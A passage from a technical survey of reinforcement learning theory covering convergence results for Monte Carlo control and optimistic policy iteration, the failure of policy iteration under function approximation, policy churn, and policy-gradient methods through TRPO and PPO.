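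The published proof started an auxiliary sequence at a time that depended on the future of the process, which the standard convergence theorems don't allow. *Errata On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Tsitsiklis, 2020) repairs this gap by defining a separate sequence for each possible starting time.

*On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Chen, 2018) and *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts* (Liu, 2020) extended the result to undiscounted tasks in which every policy is certain to finish. For many tasks in which some policies never finish, Liu adds a probability of termination to every step. If this probability is small enough, an optimal policy for the altered task is also optimal for the original one.

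Liu also allows some states to start more episodes than others, provided that the step sizes compensate. Each state's step size can be inversely proportional to its probability of starting an episode, or simply 1/n for its n-th update. However, the proof covers only initial-visit updates, and it is written for state values, so the greedy step needs a model. Liu remarks that the results extend to action values but omits the details.

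Liu tested what happens without compensation by simulating a discounted problem with two states, where staying costs 1 and moving costs 0. With one step-size schedule for both states, the estimates converged only when episodes started equally often from each state. This evidence is numerical, and Liu notes that a concrete counterexample is still missing.

### Tasks without loops, and longer lookahead

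In *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, Wang and Ross (2020) prove convergence without requiring equal frequencies, but only for episodic tasks in which an optimal policy never visits the same state twice. These include blackjack and every deterministic task in which optimal policies reach the end, such as the cliff walk. The proof holds with or without discounting.

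The proof orders the states so that optimal actions lead only to later ones, then works backwards from the end of the task. Once the policy is optimal in every state after a given one, each return that follows an optimal action from that state is an unbiased sample of the action's optimal value, so the average converges to that value. The estimates for other actions cannot stay higher, so the policy becomes optimal in that state too. The theorem does not cover the two-state example, because that task never ends and its optimal policy stays in B. *Optimistic Policy Iteration for MDPs with Acyclic Transient State Structure* (2021) contains a related result for problems where every policy produces the same graph of transitions and the graph has no loops among the states that the agent eventually leaves for good.

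Winnicki and Srikant allow loops but change the improvement step. Their algorithm chooses actions by planning H steps ahead before it relies on the stored values, much as game-playing programs such as AlphaZero do. It then follows the policy for m steps and updates every state it visited. Planning multiplies errors in the stored values by γ^(H−1), so with enough lookahead, even poor estimates lead to a nearly optimal policy. Their proof requires

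γ^(H−1) + 2(1 + γ^m) γ^(H−1) / (1 − γ) < 1

For large m, the planning depth H must be at least 30 when γ = 0.9 and at least 529 when γ = 0.99. Exact planning to such depths requires a model and is infeasible in most large problems. Winnicki and Srikant present their result as a solution to the open problem, but it does not settle the original version, in which planning looks only one action ahead.

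### Heavy discounting

Delattre and Fournier (2025), in *Markov decision processes*, proved that first-visit Monte Carlo control converges in any finite MDP if the discount factor γ is below one half, every state has some chance of starting an episode, and exploration fades at a suitable rate. With γ that low, a reward ten steps later has less than 0.1% of the weight of an immediate one, so the theorem excludes most tasks with long-term consequences.

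The threshold comes from a bound on how far errors can spread. If every estimate is within e of the optimal action value, a greedy choice can lose up to 2e, because the best action may look worse than it is by e and the chosen action may look better than it is by e. Repeating this loss at every step puts the policy's action values up to 2γe / (1 − γ) below the optimum. This bound guarantees that the error shrinks only if γ is below one third.

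Delattre and Fournier do better because no policy's expected return exceeds the optimal value, so overestimates shrink as the algorithm averages more returns. The remaining factor is γ / (1 − γ), which is below 1 when γ is below one half but reaches 9 at γ = 0.9.

The one-state problem has the same threshold. Under the good policy, the bad action is worth γ / (1 − γ), and under the bad policy, the good action is worth 1. Mixing the two rows of the table can therefore make the bad action look better only if γ is above one half. Delattre and Fournier use this problem to show that, for any such γ, convergence can fail in a broader family of algorithms whose step sizes can vary almost freely between pairs. They believe that first-visit averaging, which doesn't let step sizes vary this freely, converges for larger γ too.

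### Equal frequencies within each state

Oliviers and Vinnicombe require equal update frequencies only among the actions of the same state. Some states can start far more episodes than others, as long as every state-action pair's starting probability stays above a fixed minimum. This is much easier to arrange than equal frequencies across all states. Chess has about 10⁴⁵ positions, by their estimate, but only around ten legal moves in each, so a program can pick a position by any convenient method and then choose the first move uniformly.

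Their proof follows the sequence of policies instead of the values. Suppose that the policy takes action a in some state and that its estimate is ahead of the estimate for b. Without noise, an update moves both estimates the same fraction λ of the way to their true values under the current policy:

new gap = (1 − λ) × old gap + λ × [q(a) − q(b)]

The old gap is not negative, so if b overtakes a, q(b) must be greater than q(a), which means b is the better action under the current policy. Every switch therefore satisfies the assumption of the policy improvement theorem. As in exact policy iteration, the switching must end, and it can end only at an optimal policy.

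This argument fails when actions are updated at unequal frequencies. Suppose action a has a true value of 10 and an estimate of 5, while action b has a true value of 8 and an estimate of 4. If both estimates move halfway to their true values, they become 7.5 and 6, and a stays ahead. If a's estimate moves only a tenth of the way while b's still moves halfway, they become 5.5 and 6, and the policy switches to the worse action.

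Noise can also cause a bad switch, especially late in training, when shrinking step sizes make switches happen at ever closer ties. Oliviers and Vinnicombe show that a short run of favourable samples is enough to open a small gap in the right direction. The average trend then has a good chance of widening the gap to a fixed size, after which the remaining noise is unlikely to close it. Each switch therefore has at least some fixed probability p of being an improvement. With N policies, a run of N improvements has a probability of at least p^N. As long as the policy keeps switching, the algorithm gets new chances at such a run, and eventually one succeeds. The proof's value of p shrinks exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, so it gives little idea of how long this takes.

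This theorem is consistent with Liu's simulation, in which uneven starts caused problems. Liu's algorithm compares actions using the estimated values of the states they lead to, and those estimates change at different speeds, whereas Oliviers and Vinnicombe compare estimates within one state, which change at the same speed.

They also report experiments in which the algorithm settled at suboptimal values, even though every state-action pair kept a fixed minimum chance of starting an episode and the step sizes met the usual conditions. One cause is updating the current policy's actions much less often than the alternatives.

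The one-state problem shows how this can happen. Suppose that both estimates are near 1 and that episodes are ten times as likely to start with the action that has the lower estimate. When that is the bad action, most episodes start with it and return 9, so its estimate soon becomes the higher one. The policy then chooses the bad action, so episodes that start with the good action return only 1 and its estimate stays near 1. Episodes that start with the bad action now return 0, but they are only one in 11, so its estimate falls slowly. Soon after it drops below the other, another return of 9 pushes it back up. Both estimates settle near 1.01, and the policy takes the bad action about 99% of the time.

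The theorem covers only initial-visit updates, because with first-visit updates, how often each estimate is updated depends on where the policy leads. Initial-visit updates leave most of each episode unused, but this doesn't necessarily slow learning much. In a small test with γ = 0.5, Oliviers and Vinnicombe ran each version 1,000 times from two sets of starting estimates. From one set, first-visit runs took an average of 43 updates to settle on the optimal policy, while initial-visit runs had the optimal policy throughout. From the other set, the two versions took 68 and 70 updates on average.

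The table lists the guarantees, which all concern expected return under the specified reward. Step sizes must decay at a suitable rate in every sampled method.

| Algorithm | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Modified policy iteration | Known model, γ below 1, any number of sweeps | Optimal values and policy |
| Separate evaluation and improvement of single states | Known model, γ below 1, both kinds of update continue in every state, low enough starting values | Optimal values and policy; may cycle from other starting values |
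| Q-learning | γ below 1, every pair gets updates forever | Optimal action values, even if the agent keeps exploring |
| Sarsa (Singh and colleagues) | As for Q-learning, and exploration fades to zero | Optimal action values and behaviour |
| Monte Carlo, equal frequencies (Tsitsiklis; Chen; Liu) | γ below 1, or every policy finishes | Optimal values |
| Monte Carlo, first-visit (Wang and Ross) | Exploring starts, no state revisited under an optimal policy | Optimal values and policy |
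| Monte Carlo with lookahead (Winnicki and Srikant) | Model for planning, γ below 1, large enough H | Optimal values |
| Monte Carlo, first-visit (Delattre and Fournier) | γ below one half, exploration fades to zero | Policy's value approaches the optimum |
| Monte Carlo, initial-visit (Oliviers and Vinnicombe) | γ below 1 or every policy finishes, equal frequencies within each state | Optimal values and policy |
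| Monte Carlo, first-visit, with none of these restrictions | Exploring starts only | Open |

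## What is guaranteed when values are approximated?

Backgammon has too many positions for a table of values, so a program has to calculate each value from a formula, such as a neural network or a weighted sum of a few features of the position. Learning adjusts the numbers in the formula, called its parameters. There are usually far fewer parameters than states, so a change that corrects one state's value also alters many others, and some error remains however long the program trains.

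With this kind of function approximation, policy iteration may never settle on one policy. If the errors are small in every state, we can still bound how much return the policy loses. If they are small only in the states that the current policy visits, the algorithm can end at the worst policy available, whatever policy it starts from.

### When the error is small in every state

Suppose that each evaluation produces estimates v̂ within e of the true values in every state, and that the next policy is greedy for v̂. The policies may keep changing forever, but in the long run their values fall short of the optimal values by at most

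2γe / (1 − γ)²

Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces this bound to a 1996 book that he wrote with John Tsitsiklis. It follows in three steps:

1. The estimated value of an action includes γ times the estimate for the next state, so it is wrong by at most γe. As before, a greedy choice can lose at most twice the error, which is 2γe here.
2. With exact values, the new policy would be at least as good as the old one. With errors, it may lose 2γe at every step, so its values can fall below the old policy's by up to 2γe (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe / (1 − γ).
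3. Let L be the old policy's largest shortfall from the optimal values. One exact greedy step followed by the old policy would cut this to γL. The new policy may lose 2γe on that step, and afterwards it may be worse than the old policy by the amount in step 2. After discounting, these two losses add up to 2γe / (1 − γ), so the new shortfall is at most γL + 2γe / (1 − γ).

Repeating the third step brings L down to the value that the step leaves unchanged, which is the bound. If the policies happen to converge, the old and new policies are the same, so only the loss of 2γe per step remains and the bound improves to 2γe / (1 − γ).

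The table shows both bounds for e = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| γ | Highest possible value | Bound in general | Bound if the policies converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 1.98 |

At γ = 0.99, no policy can fall short by more than 100, so a bound of 198 gives no information. Bringing the bound below 100 would require every estimate to be accurate to about 0.005, or one part in 20,000 of the range. Bertsekas reports that the bounds are often pessimistic in practice, and that a few iterations usually bring most of the improvement. This describes problems people have already tried, and a new problem may behave differently. Like the earlier guarantees, the bound applies only to the specified reward.

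### When the error is small on average

No one can check the error in every one of 10²⁰ states. Training usually minimises the average squared error over a sample of states, and this average can be very small even when a few states have very large errors. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, credit Rémi Munos (2003) with identifying conditions under which a small average error still limits the loss.

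These conditions concern coverage: the average has to give enough weight to the states that a policy might reach. In a simple version, μ(s) is the weight of state s in the average, and there is a number C such that

p(s′ | s, a) ≤ C μ(s′)

for every state s, action a and next state s′. If ē is the root-mean-square error under these weights, then the expected size of the error after any action is at most √C ē. The proof above uses the errors only through such expectations, so it still works with √C ē in place of e, and the loss is at most

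2γ √C ē / (1 − γ)²

C is large when an action is likely to lead to a state with little weight. For example, if a deterministic problem has 10,000 states and the average weights them equally, C is 10,000. The average error must then be 100 times smaller than e to give the same guarantee. If some reachable state has no weight, no value of C is large enough, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Many algorithms weight each state by how often the current policy visits it, which is called the on-policy distribution. A deterministic policy in a deterministic problem follows a single path from its starting state, so every state off that path has zero weight. But to improve the policy, the algorithm has to compare staying on the path with leaving it.

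### Three small examples

Young and Sutton built three examples to show how badly policy iteration can fail when values are approximated. In each, the agent starts in state A and goes either left, through B and D, or right, through C and E, to the end. That is its only choice, nothing is random, and there is no discount. Leaving A earns nothing, and the later rewards add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so going right is always optimal.

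The approximation has three parameters: the value of A, the shared value of B and E, and the shared value of C and D. No path contains two states that share a parameter, so the algorithm can evaluate either deterministic policy exactly in every state the policy visits.

To improve the policy, the algorithm compares the estimates for B and C, whose true values are always 0 and 2. But when the policy goes left, the estimate for C is the value of D, and when it goes right, the estimate for B is the value of E.

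| Example | Rewards after B and D | Rewards after C and E | Estimates for B and C when going left | Estimates for B and C when going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1, 1 | −1, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Alternates forever |
| Second | 1, −1 | 3, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps either policy |
| Third | 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always goes left |

In the first example, each policy makes the other look better, whereas in the second, each makes itself look better. The outcome in the second example therefore depends on the initial policy. If that policy goes right with probability ρ, the algorithm ends on the left path when ρ is at most a quarter and on the right path otherwise.

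In the third example, the left path always looks better by exactly 1, whatever the policy's probability ρ of going right. Each shared estimate is an average weighted by visits, which gives 3ρ for B and 3ρ − 1 for C. A single round of evaluation and improvement therefore produces the worse policy, even if the algorithm starts from the optimal policy and evaluates it perfectly.

The algorithm fits values in the states the current policy visits, but improves the policy using values in other states. More data from the current policy would not help, because the error on that data is already zero. The bound for small errors in every state still holds but is useless here, because errors in the unvisited states are as large as 3 and the choice is worth only 2. A reward model can fail in a similar way on outputs unlike its training data.

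The examples use full evaluations and complete returns, but Young and Sutton show that value iteration with the same approximation has the same resting points. They also ran Q-learning and two actor-critic algorithms, which store a policy separately and train it using a learned estimate of its value function, called a critic. In the third example, all three algorithms consistently ended on the worse path. Q-learning moved towards the better path at first, then away from it as its evaluation improved.

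In the first example, Q-learning kept oscillating, while the actor-critic algorithms settled on a random mixture of the two paths. The estimates there are 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C, which are equal when ρ is one half, so the mixture earns a return of 1.

A bigger neural network can avoid these problems. When each state had its own input, a network with four hidden units learned good policies in all three examples. A network with two hidden units could not represent all the values at once. In the third example, it converged to values that favoured the worse path in 23 of 30 runs and oscillated in the other 7, but in the second example it eventually found the better policy in every run.

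Young and Sutton argue that standard benchmarks may hide the difficulty. An Atari game is 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that learn to play it can be more than 4,000 kilobytes. An agent in a world much larger than its network would have to give up accuracy somewhere.

### Oscillation and chattering

Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that Sarsa with an ε-greedy policy can oscillate when it uses function approximation. In 2001 he proved that its parameters stay within a bounded region, but this result gives little idea of how good the policies in that region are.

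In *Approximate Policy Iteration*, Bertsekas (2010) explains the oscillation by dividing the possible parameter settings into regions, one for each greedy policy. Each policy also has a target, the setting that fully evaluating it would produce. If the target lies in that policy's own region, the algorithm can stop there. Otherwise, the next policy is the one whose region contains the target. Since there are finitely many policies, an algorithm that never stops must eventually cycle through the same ones.

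He gives an example with two states and one parameter r, where the value estimates must be r in state 1 and 2r in state 2. In state 1, the agent can try to stay or can leave for state 2. Staying nearly always works and then earns a reward, which we can set to 1. Everything else earns nothing, and state 2 always leads back to state 1. With γ = 0.9, staying is optimal and worth nearly 10.

If the policy leaves, all returns are 0, so r = 0 and staying looks better. If the policy stays, it spends nearly all its time in state 1, so r is close to 10. State 2 then seems to be worth about 20, although its true value is about 9. Leaving looks worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and staying only 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the policy switches back to leaving, and the algorithm keeps alternating between the best policy and the worst.

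Optimistic policy iteration gradually raises r while the policy is to stay and lowers it while the policy is to leave. The policy switches whenever r crosses 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. If the step sizes shrink, r converges to that value while the policy keeps switching, which Bertsekas calls chattering. He warns that the policies involved may be poor and that there is often no way to compare them with the optimum. He also suspects that oscillation explains some disappointing results of approximate policy iteration on Tetris.

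The outcome can also depend on chance. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) tested a variant of DQN, a form of Q-learning that trains on stored experience, on a problem with two states and two actions. The approximation could represent the optimal action values exactly. Three runs began with the same parameters, close to the optimal policy. One run returned to that policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third oscillated between two suboptimal policies.

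To explain this, Gopalan and Thoppe study the average direction of the updates. Inside a region, the updates pull the parameters towards the current policy's target, but the direction changes abruptly at the boundary between two regions. If the updates on both sides point towards the boundary, the parameters slide along it until they reach a point where the two pulls cancel. The parameters then stay there while the policy chatters.

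They prove that this model describes the long-run behaviour of Sarsa and Q-learning with linear approximation, which estimates values as weighted sums of features. The theorem assumes shrinking step sizes and states drawn directly from the on-policy distribution. For Q-learning, it also needs a condition that keeps the parameters bounded. In the problem with three outcomes, the model has three stable resting points. Another of their examples has only one, at the worst of the four deterministic policies. When Q-learning uses a table of values instead, its only resting point is at the optimal values.

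### Policy churn in deep networks

In deep networks, the greedy policy changes much faster than these examples suggest. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared greedy actions before and after single updates in two algorithms learning Atari games. An update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for one algorithm and 6% for the other. At such rates, a typical run of ten million updates changes the greedy action in an average state about a million times. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

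Most of these changes don't seem to be improvements. In the game Pong, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after the score had stopped rising.

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn by taking a partly trained network and changing one thing at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of training data, and also when they replaced Q-learning's moving targets with complete returns. Churn fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with linear approximation. They conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

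They don't think this is the oscillation Bertsekas described, because that oscillation comes from an approximation with too little capacity, and larger networks churned more. They suggest that churn does little damage because many different policies earn the same return in these games. It even helps the agent explore. In many games, the agent learned well without random actions. But when they also made it act on an older copy of the network that changed much less often, performance collapsed in most games.

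The policy improvement theorem assumes that, in every state, switching to the new policy's action and then following the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. An algorithm that changes its chosen action in a tenth of all states after a small batch of experience probably violates this assumption, so something else must explain its success.

### The cost of stability

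One way to prevent oscillation is to keep the weights in the average fixed when the policy changes. Bertsekas recommends aggregation, which merges groups of states into single states of a smaller MDP. Fixed probabilities determine which original state the agent is in when it enters a merged state. Policy iteration on the smaller MDP converges, so the better bound of 2γe / (1 − γ) applies.

The result may still be a bad policy. Suppose that, in Young and Sutton's first example, we merge B with E and C with D, with equal probabilities in each pair. The pair containing B is then worth 4/3 and the pair containing C is worth 2/3. The oscillation stops, but the algorithm always goes left.

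Another remedy limits how sharply the policy responds to the values. Greedy policies can switch completely after a tiny change in an estimate. Theodore Perkins and Doina Precup proved in 2002 that a form of approximate policy iteration converges to a single solution from any initial policy if every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy changes gradually enough as the values change. Young and Sutton describe these conditions as fairly restrictive. Without the limit on how sharply it responds, a policy that changes smoothly with the values has at least one fixed point but may have several.

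The table shows the returns when we replace the greedy step in the three examples with a softmax policy that divides the values by 2 before taking exponentials. The table's last row uses the true values of B and C.

| Example | Return with greedy improvement | Return with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| First | Alternates between 0 and 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0 or 2, depending on the start | 1.44 |
| Third | 0 | 0.76 |
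| Exact values | 2 | 1.46 |

In each example, the softmax policy converges to the same mixture from any start. But in the third, its return is lower than the 1 that choosing at random would get. It also loses about a quarter of the return when the values are correct, because it still takes the worse path some of the time.

Algorithms can also evaluate states that the current policy rarely reaches. Bertsekas suggests starting many short simulations from a varied set of states, or occasionally taking actions from another policy. The first requires a simulator that can start in any state, and the second requires an agent that sometimes takes actions other than the one it estimates is best. Evaluating under a distribution that stays fixed throughout training may also reduce the problem, but Young and Sutton point out that the data-collecting policy then limits what the agent can achieve.

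### Discounting uncertain values

Softmax treats a well-tested estimate and a wild guess alike. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, propose an update that relies less on the less certain estimates. It changes the probability of each action according to

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(w × estimated advantage / β)

w = k / (k + σ²)

The symbol ∝ means that the update rescales the results to add up to 1. σ² is the variance of the error in the advantage estimate for that action, and k is the variance that we expect among true advantages before seeing any data. The constant β controls a penalty on the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. (Conservative and trust-region methods also limit the size of policy changes.)

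For example, suppose k = β = 1 and an action has an estimated advantage of 1. If the estimate is certain, the update multiplies the action's probability by 2.72 before rescaling. If σ² is 3, then w is 1/4 and the factor is only 1.28. Uncertainty also weakens the update for actions that look bad. With an estimated advantage of −1, the factor is 0.37 if the estimate is certain and 0.78 if σ² is 3. The method therefore differs from ordinary pessimism, which lowers the value of every uncertain action.

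The derivation assumes that errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent across states and actions. Oren and colleagues then simplify the problem by replacing each uncertain advantage with its expected value. The update is optimal for this simplified problem, but other assumptions would lead to other updates.

They also prove that repeated updates converge to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof covers finite-horizon problems in which every action starts with nonzero probability, each evaluation has fresh, independent errors, and the algorithm is given the error variances. These variances must also shrink to zero, so the proof doesn't cover a network whose errors persist from one evaluation to the next.

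Their experiments tested the update in four settings.

| Setting | Standard method | Where the uncertainty estimate came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 grid problems, exact values plus artificial noise | Policy iteration with several kinds of improvement | Known variance of the noise | Better than every alternative after 40 iterations |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | Gumbel AlphaZero | How often the search tried each move | 107.8 Elo points stronger |
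| 10 simulated control tasks | Soft Actor-Critic | Disagreement between two critics | Higher average return |
| Simulated movement in 4 environments, learned from stored data | ReBRAC | Disagreement between two critics | Higher average return |

The grid experiment is the cleanest comparison, but its noise matches the assumptions behind the update. The alternatives tested included greedy improvement, a conservative update and two pessimistic methods, and the pessimistic methods brought no benefit.

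The Go experiment is a harder test because the program has to estimate its own uncertainty. Oren and colleagues trained five copies of each program on 34 million frames. The program that estimated its uncertainty led the standard one by 107.8 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess), which corresponds to winning about 65% of games. When they added a network output that predicts the value of each move, the lead rose to 277 points, or about 83% of games. The standard program got worse with the same output, which suggests that the extra predictions helped only a program that also estimated how reliable they were.

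The two control experiments used an approximate version of the update and a crude measure of uncertainty, the disagreement between two critics, which can be small even when both are wrong. The update also needs extra settings, which were tuned separately for each method. It moves slowly towards actions with little data, so an agent may need some other reason to try them.

The errors in Young and Sutton's examples come from shared parameters rather than random noise, and they recur every time the algorithm evaluates the same policy. A good uncertainty estimate could still help by giving little weight to the path the policy never takes. In the third example, this would slow the drift from the right path to the left, but an agent that began on the left would still have no reason to switch.

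## How do policy-gradient methods change the improvement step?

Policy-gradient methods avoid the sudden switches of greedy policies. They store the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and calculate how the expected return would change if each parameter changed slightly. Then they move all the parameters a small distance in the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

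The improvement step therefore no longer selects the best action in each state. The policy changes smoothly, and the algorithm can learn without a value function. However, a policy can be far from optimal and still have a gradient close to zero, so progress can be extremely slow where a greedy step would improve the policy immediately.

### The policy-gradient theorem

Write θ for the parameters and J(θ) for the expected return from the start of an episode. In a small problem, θ can be a table with one number for each state-action pair, called a preference, and a softmax turns the preferences into probabilities. In a large problem, a neural network computes the preferences. Gradient ascent then repeats the update

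θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

where ∇J(θ) lists the rate of change of J with respect to each parameter and α is the step size.

Calculating this gradient looks difficult, because a change in θ affects both the agent's actions and the states it reaches. The effect on the states depends on the environment, which may be unknown. The policy-gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, removes this difficulty. The derivation starts from v(s) = Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) and applies the product rule:

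∇v(s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) q(s, a) + Σ π(a | s) ∇q(s, a)

The sum with ∇π is the effect of changing the action probabilities in s itself. The sum with ∇q is the effect of changing the policy later on. Since q(s, a) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the reward for a given action does not depend on θ, this sum is just γ times the expected ∇v of the next state. We can expand that ∇v in the same way, and so on. Every state that the agent passes through contributes one term with ∇π, so

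∇J(θ) = Σ N(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) q(s, a)

where the outer sum is over states and the inner one over actions. N(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the current policy, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. The formula contains no derivative of N, so we don't need to know how the policy affects the states the agent reaches.

Write adv(s, a) for the advantage of a in s. For a softmax policy with a table of preferences, the theorem gives

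∂J / ∂θ(s, a) = N(s) × π(a | s) × adv(s, a)

### From REINFORCE to actor-critic

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, estimates the gradient from complete episodes. Because ∇π equals π times ∇log π, the sum over actions is an average over the actions that the agent actually takes, and the return G after an action is an unbiased estimate of its q. So for each step t of an episode, the algorithm makes the update

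θ ← θ + α γᵗ G ∇log π(a | s)

Moving the policy's parameters along ∇log π(a | s) makes the chosen action more likely, and REINFORCE moves them further when the return is larger. It needs neither a model of the environment nor a value function.

Its updates are noisy, though. Suppose the agent in the two-state example always stays in A and chooses each of the two actions in B half the time. In B, "stay" is then worth 11 and "return" is worth 9. Every update makes the chosen action more likely, and the updates favour "stay" only by the difference between 11 and 9.

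Subtracting a baseline of 10 from each return solves most of this problem. On average, "stay" then gets a push of +1 and "return" a push of −1. The baseline b(s) can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. The action probabilities in each state add to 1, so Σ ∇π(a | s) b(s) = 0, and the expected update stays the same. A poor baseline makes learning noisier but doesn't bias it. b(s) is usually an estimate of v(s), which makes G − b(s) an estimate of the advantage.

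Actor-critic methods also use the learned values in place of later rewards. The actor is the policy. After a single step, the algorithm uses the critic's estimate v̂ to compute

δ = r + γ v̂(s′) − v̂(s)

and puts δ in place of G. If v̂ is correct, the expected value of δ is the advantage. The agent can now learn before the episode ends, and the updates are less noisy. But an error in v̂(s′) does bias the update, because the next state depends on the action. Many algorithms compromise by adding up several real rewards before they rely on the critic.

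This difference matters in Young and Sutton's third example. Shared parameters made the worse path look better by 1, and both actor-critic algorithms ended up taking it. REINFORCE would compare the actual returns, 0 on the left and 2 on the right, and learn to go right.

### Gradient steps and greedy steps

Suppose the policy in the two-state example stays in A and takes "stay" in B with probability 0.001. The action values in B are almost the same as under the original policy, about 10.1 for "stay" and 9 for "return", so a greedy step switches to "stay" at once.

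The gradient for "stay" contains the action's current probability as a factor, so if episodes start in B, the gradient is only about 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. With a step size of 1 and the action values held fixed, "stay" takes about 460 steps to become the more likely action. This delay comes entirely from the low starting probability, since the estimates are exact and the advantage is as large as before.

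The exponential-weight update avoids this factor. It multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its advantage, then rescales. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, each step roughly triples the odds of "stay", however unlikely it was. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, "stay" becomes the likelier action after seven steps.

Gradient steps also depend on how often the agent visits each state, while an exact greedy step updates every state regardless of visits. Suppose episodes start in A instead, and the policy there sometimes takes "move". This action looks bad at first because it leads to B, and the agent will probably return. The updates therefore make "move" rarer, with a probability roughly proportional to 1/t after t steps, so the total number of visits to B grows only as log t. By a rough calculation, raising the probability of "stay" in B from 0.001 to 0.002 would take more than 10⁴⁰⁰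 steps. Policy iteration with exact values solves the whole problem in two improvement steps.

When states share parameters, a gradient step cannot choose each state's action separately. It may make the policy worse in rarely visited states in exchange for larger gains elsewhere. A small enough step still raises the expected return from the start, but the policy improvement theorem no longer applies.

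Sharing parameters between states can also make a random policy better than any deterministic one. Sutton and Barto describe a corridor of three states that look identical to the agent, but the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped in the middle one. Each step gives a reward of −1. An ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 has to favour the same action in every state, and its expected return is below −44 if it favours "right" and below −82 if it favours "left". Choosing "right" with a probability of about 0.59 gives an expected return of −11.6. A policy-gradient method can learn this probability, but methods that choose actions by their estimated values have no natural way to do so.

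A greedy step needs a value estimate for every action it compares, including those the policy never takes. REINFORCE needs only the returns of actions the agent has tried, but it learns nothing about an action's value until the agent tries it.

### Why a large step can backfire

The gradient describes the effect of very small changes. For changes of any size, Sham Kakade and John Langford gave an exact formula in 2002, the performance difference lemma:

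J(π′) − J(π) = Σ N′(s) Σ π′(a | s) adv(s, a)

The advantages are those of the old policy π, but N′ counts visits under the new policy π′. The formula sums the one-step differences in the proof of the policy improvement theorem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists the lemma among the field's foundational tools.

N′ is usually unknown until the new policy is run. Many algorithms therefore replace it with N, the visits under the old policy, to get an objective called the surrogate. Its slope is correct at the old policy, but it can be badly wrong for large policy changes.

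For example, suppose the old policy stays in both A and B, with values 10 and 20, and episodes start in A. A candidate policy takes "move" in A and "return" in B. "Move" has an advantage of 18 − 10 = 8. The old policy makes 10 discounted visits to A and none to B, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 80. But the candidate moves back and forth without earning anything, so the return falls from 10 to 0. The surrogate leaves out the bad choice in B, which has an advantage of 9 − 20 = −11, because the old policy never goes there.

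Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, takes the candidate's action with a small probability m and the old policy's action otherwise. The table shows the result for this example.

| Mixing probability m | Gain predicted by the surrogate | Actual change in return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 40 | −2.75 |
| 1 | 80 | −10 |

A small m works because the agent rarely departs from the old policy's path. After t steps, the chance that it has followed the candidate at least once is at most mt, and until then it visits the same states as before. If M is the size of the candidate's largest advantage or disadvantage in any state, adding up the possible errors gives

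actual gain ≥ predicted gain − 2γMm² / (1 − γ)²

The predicted gain is proportional to m and the penalty to m², so whenever the surrogate predicts a gain, a small enough m guarantees an actual gain. Here M is 11 and the penalty is 1,980m², so m = 0.01 guarantees a gain of at least 0.6. The largest guaranteed gain is about 0.8, at m = 0.02.

Small steps also help when the values are only approximate. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) compares the error bounds for several algorithms. Approximate policy iteration needs training data that cover the states any sequence of policies might reach, whereas conservative policy iteration needs data that cover only the states an optimal policy visits.

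### TRPO and PPO

Conservative policy iteration adds another policy to the mixture at every step, so the program has to store more and more of them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this is why few people use it. In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any two policies in their work on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which can train a single neural network. Let D be the largest amount of probability that moves between actions in any state, and let M now be the size of the largest advantage of any action. Then

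actual gain ≥ predicted gain − 4γMD² / (1 − γ)²

D² is never larger than the maximum KL divergence between the two policies over all states, so a penalty on that divergence gives a similar bound.

This guarantee covers only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, the predicted gain is at most 200MD and the penalty is 39,600MD², so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if D is below about 0.005. That means moving at most half a percentage point of probability in any state. The bound motivates TRPO, but in practice TRPO takes larger steps than the bound covers. TRPO limits the average KL divergence over visited states to a fixed amount, then shortens the step if the surrogate has not improved on the sampled data.

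Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler. It collects a batch of experience and makes several gradient updates on it. For each sampled action, it calculates the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Clipping stops the objective from increasing further once this ratio rises above a limit such as 1.2 for an action with a positive estimated advantage, or falls below a limit such as 0.8 for an action with a negative one.

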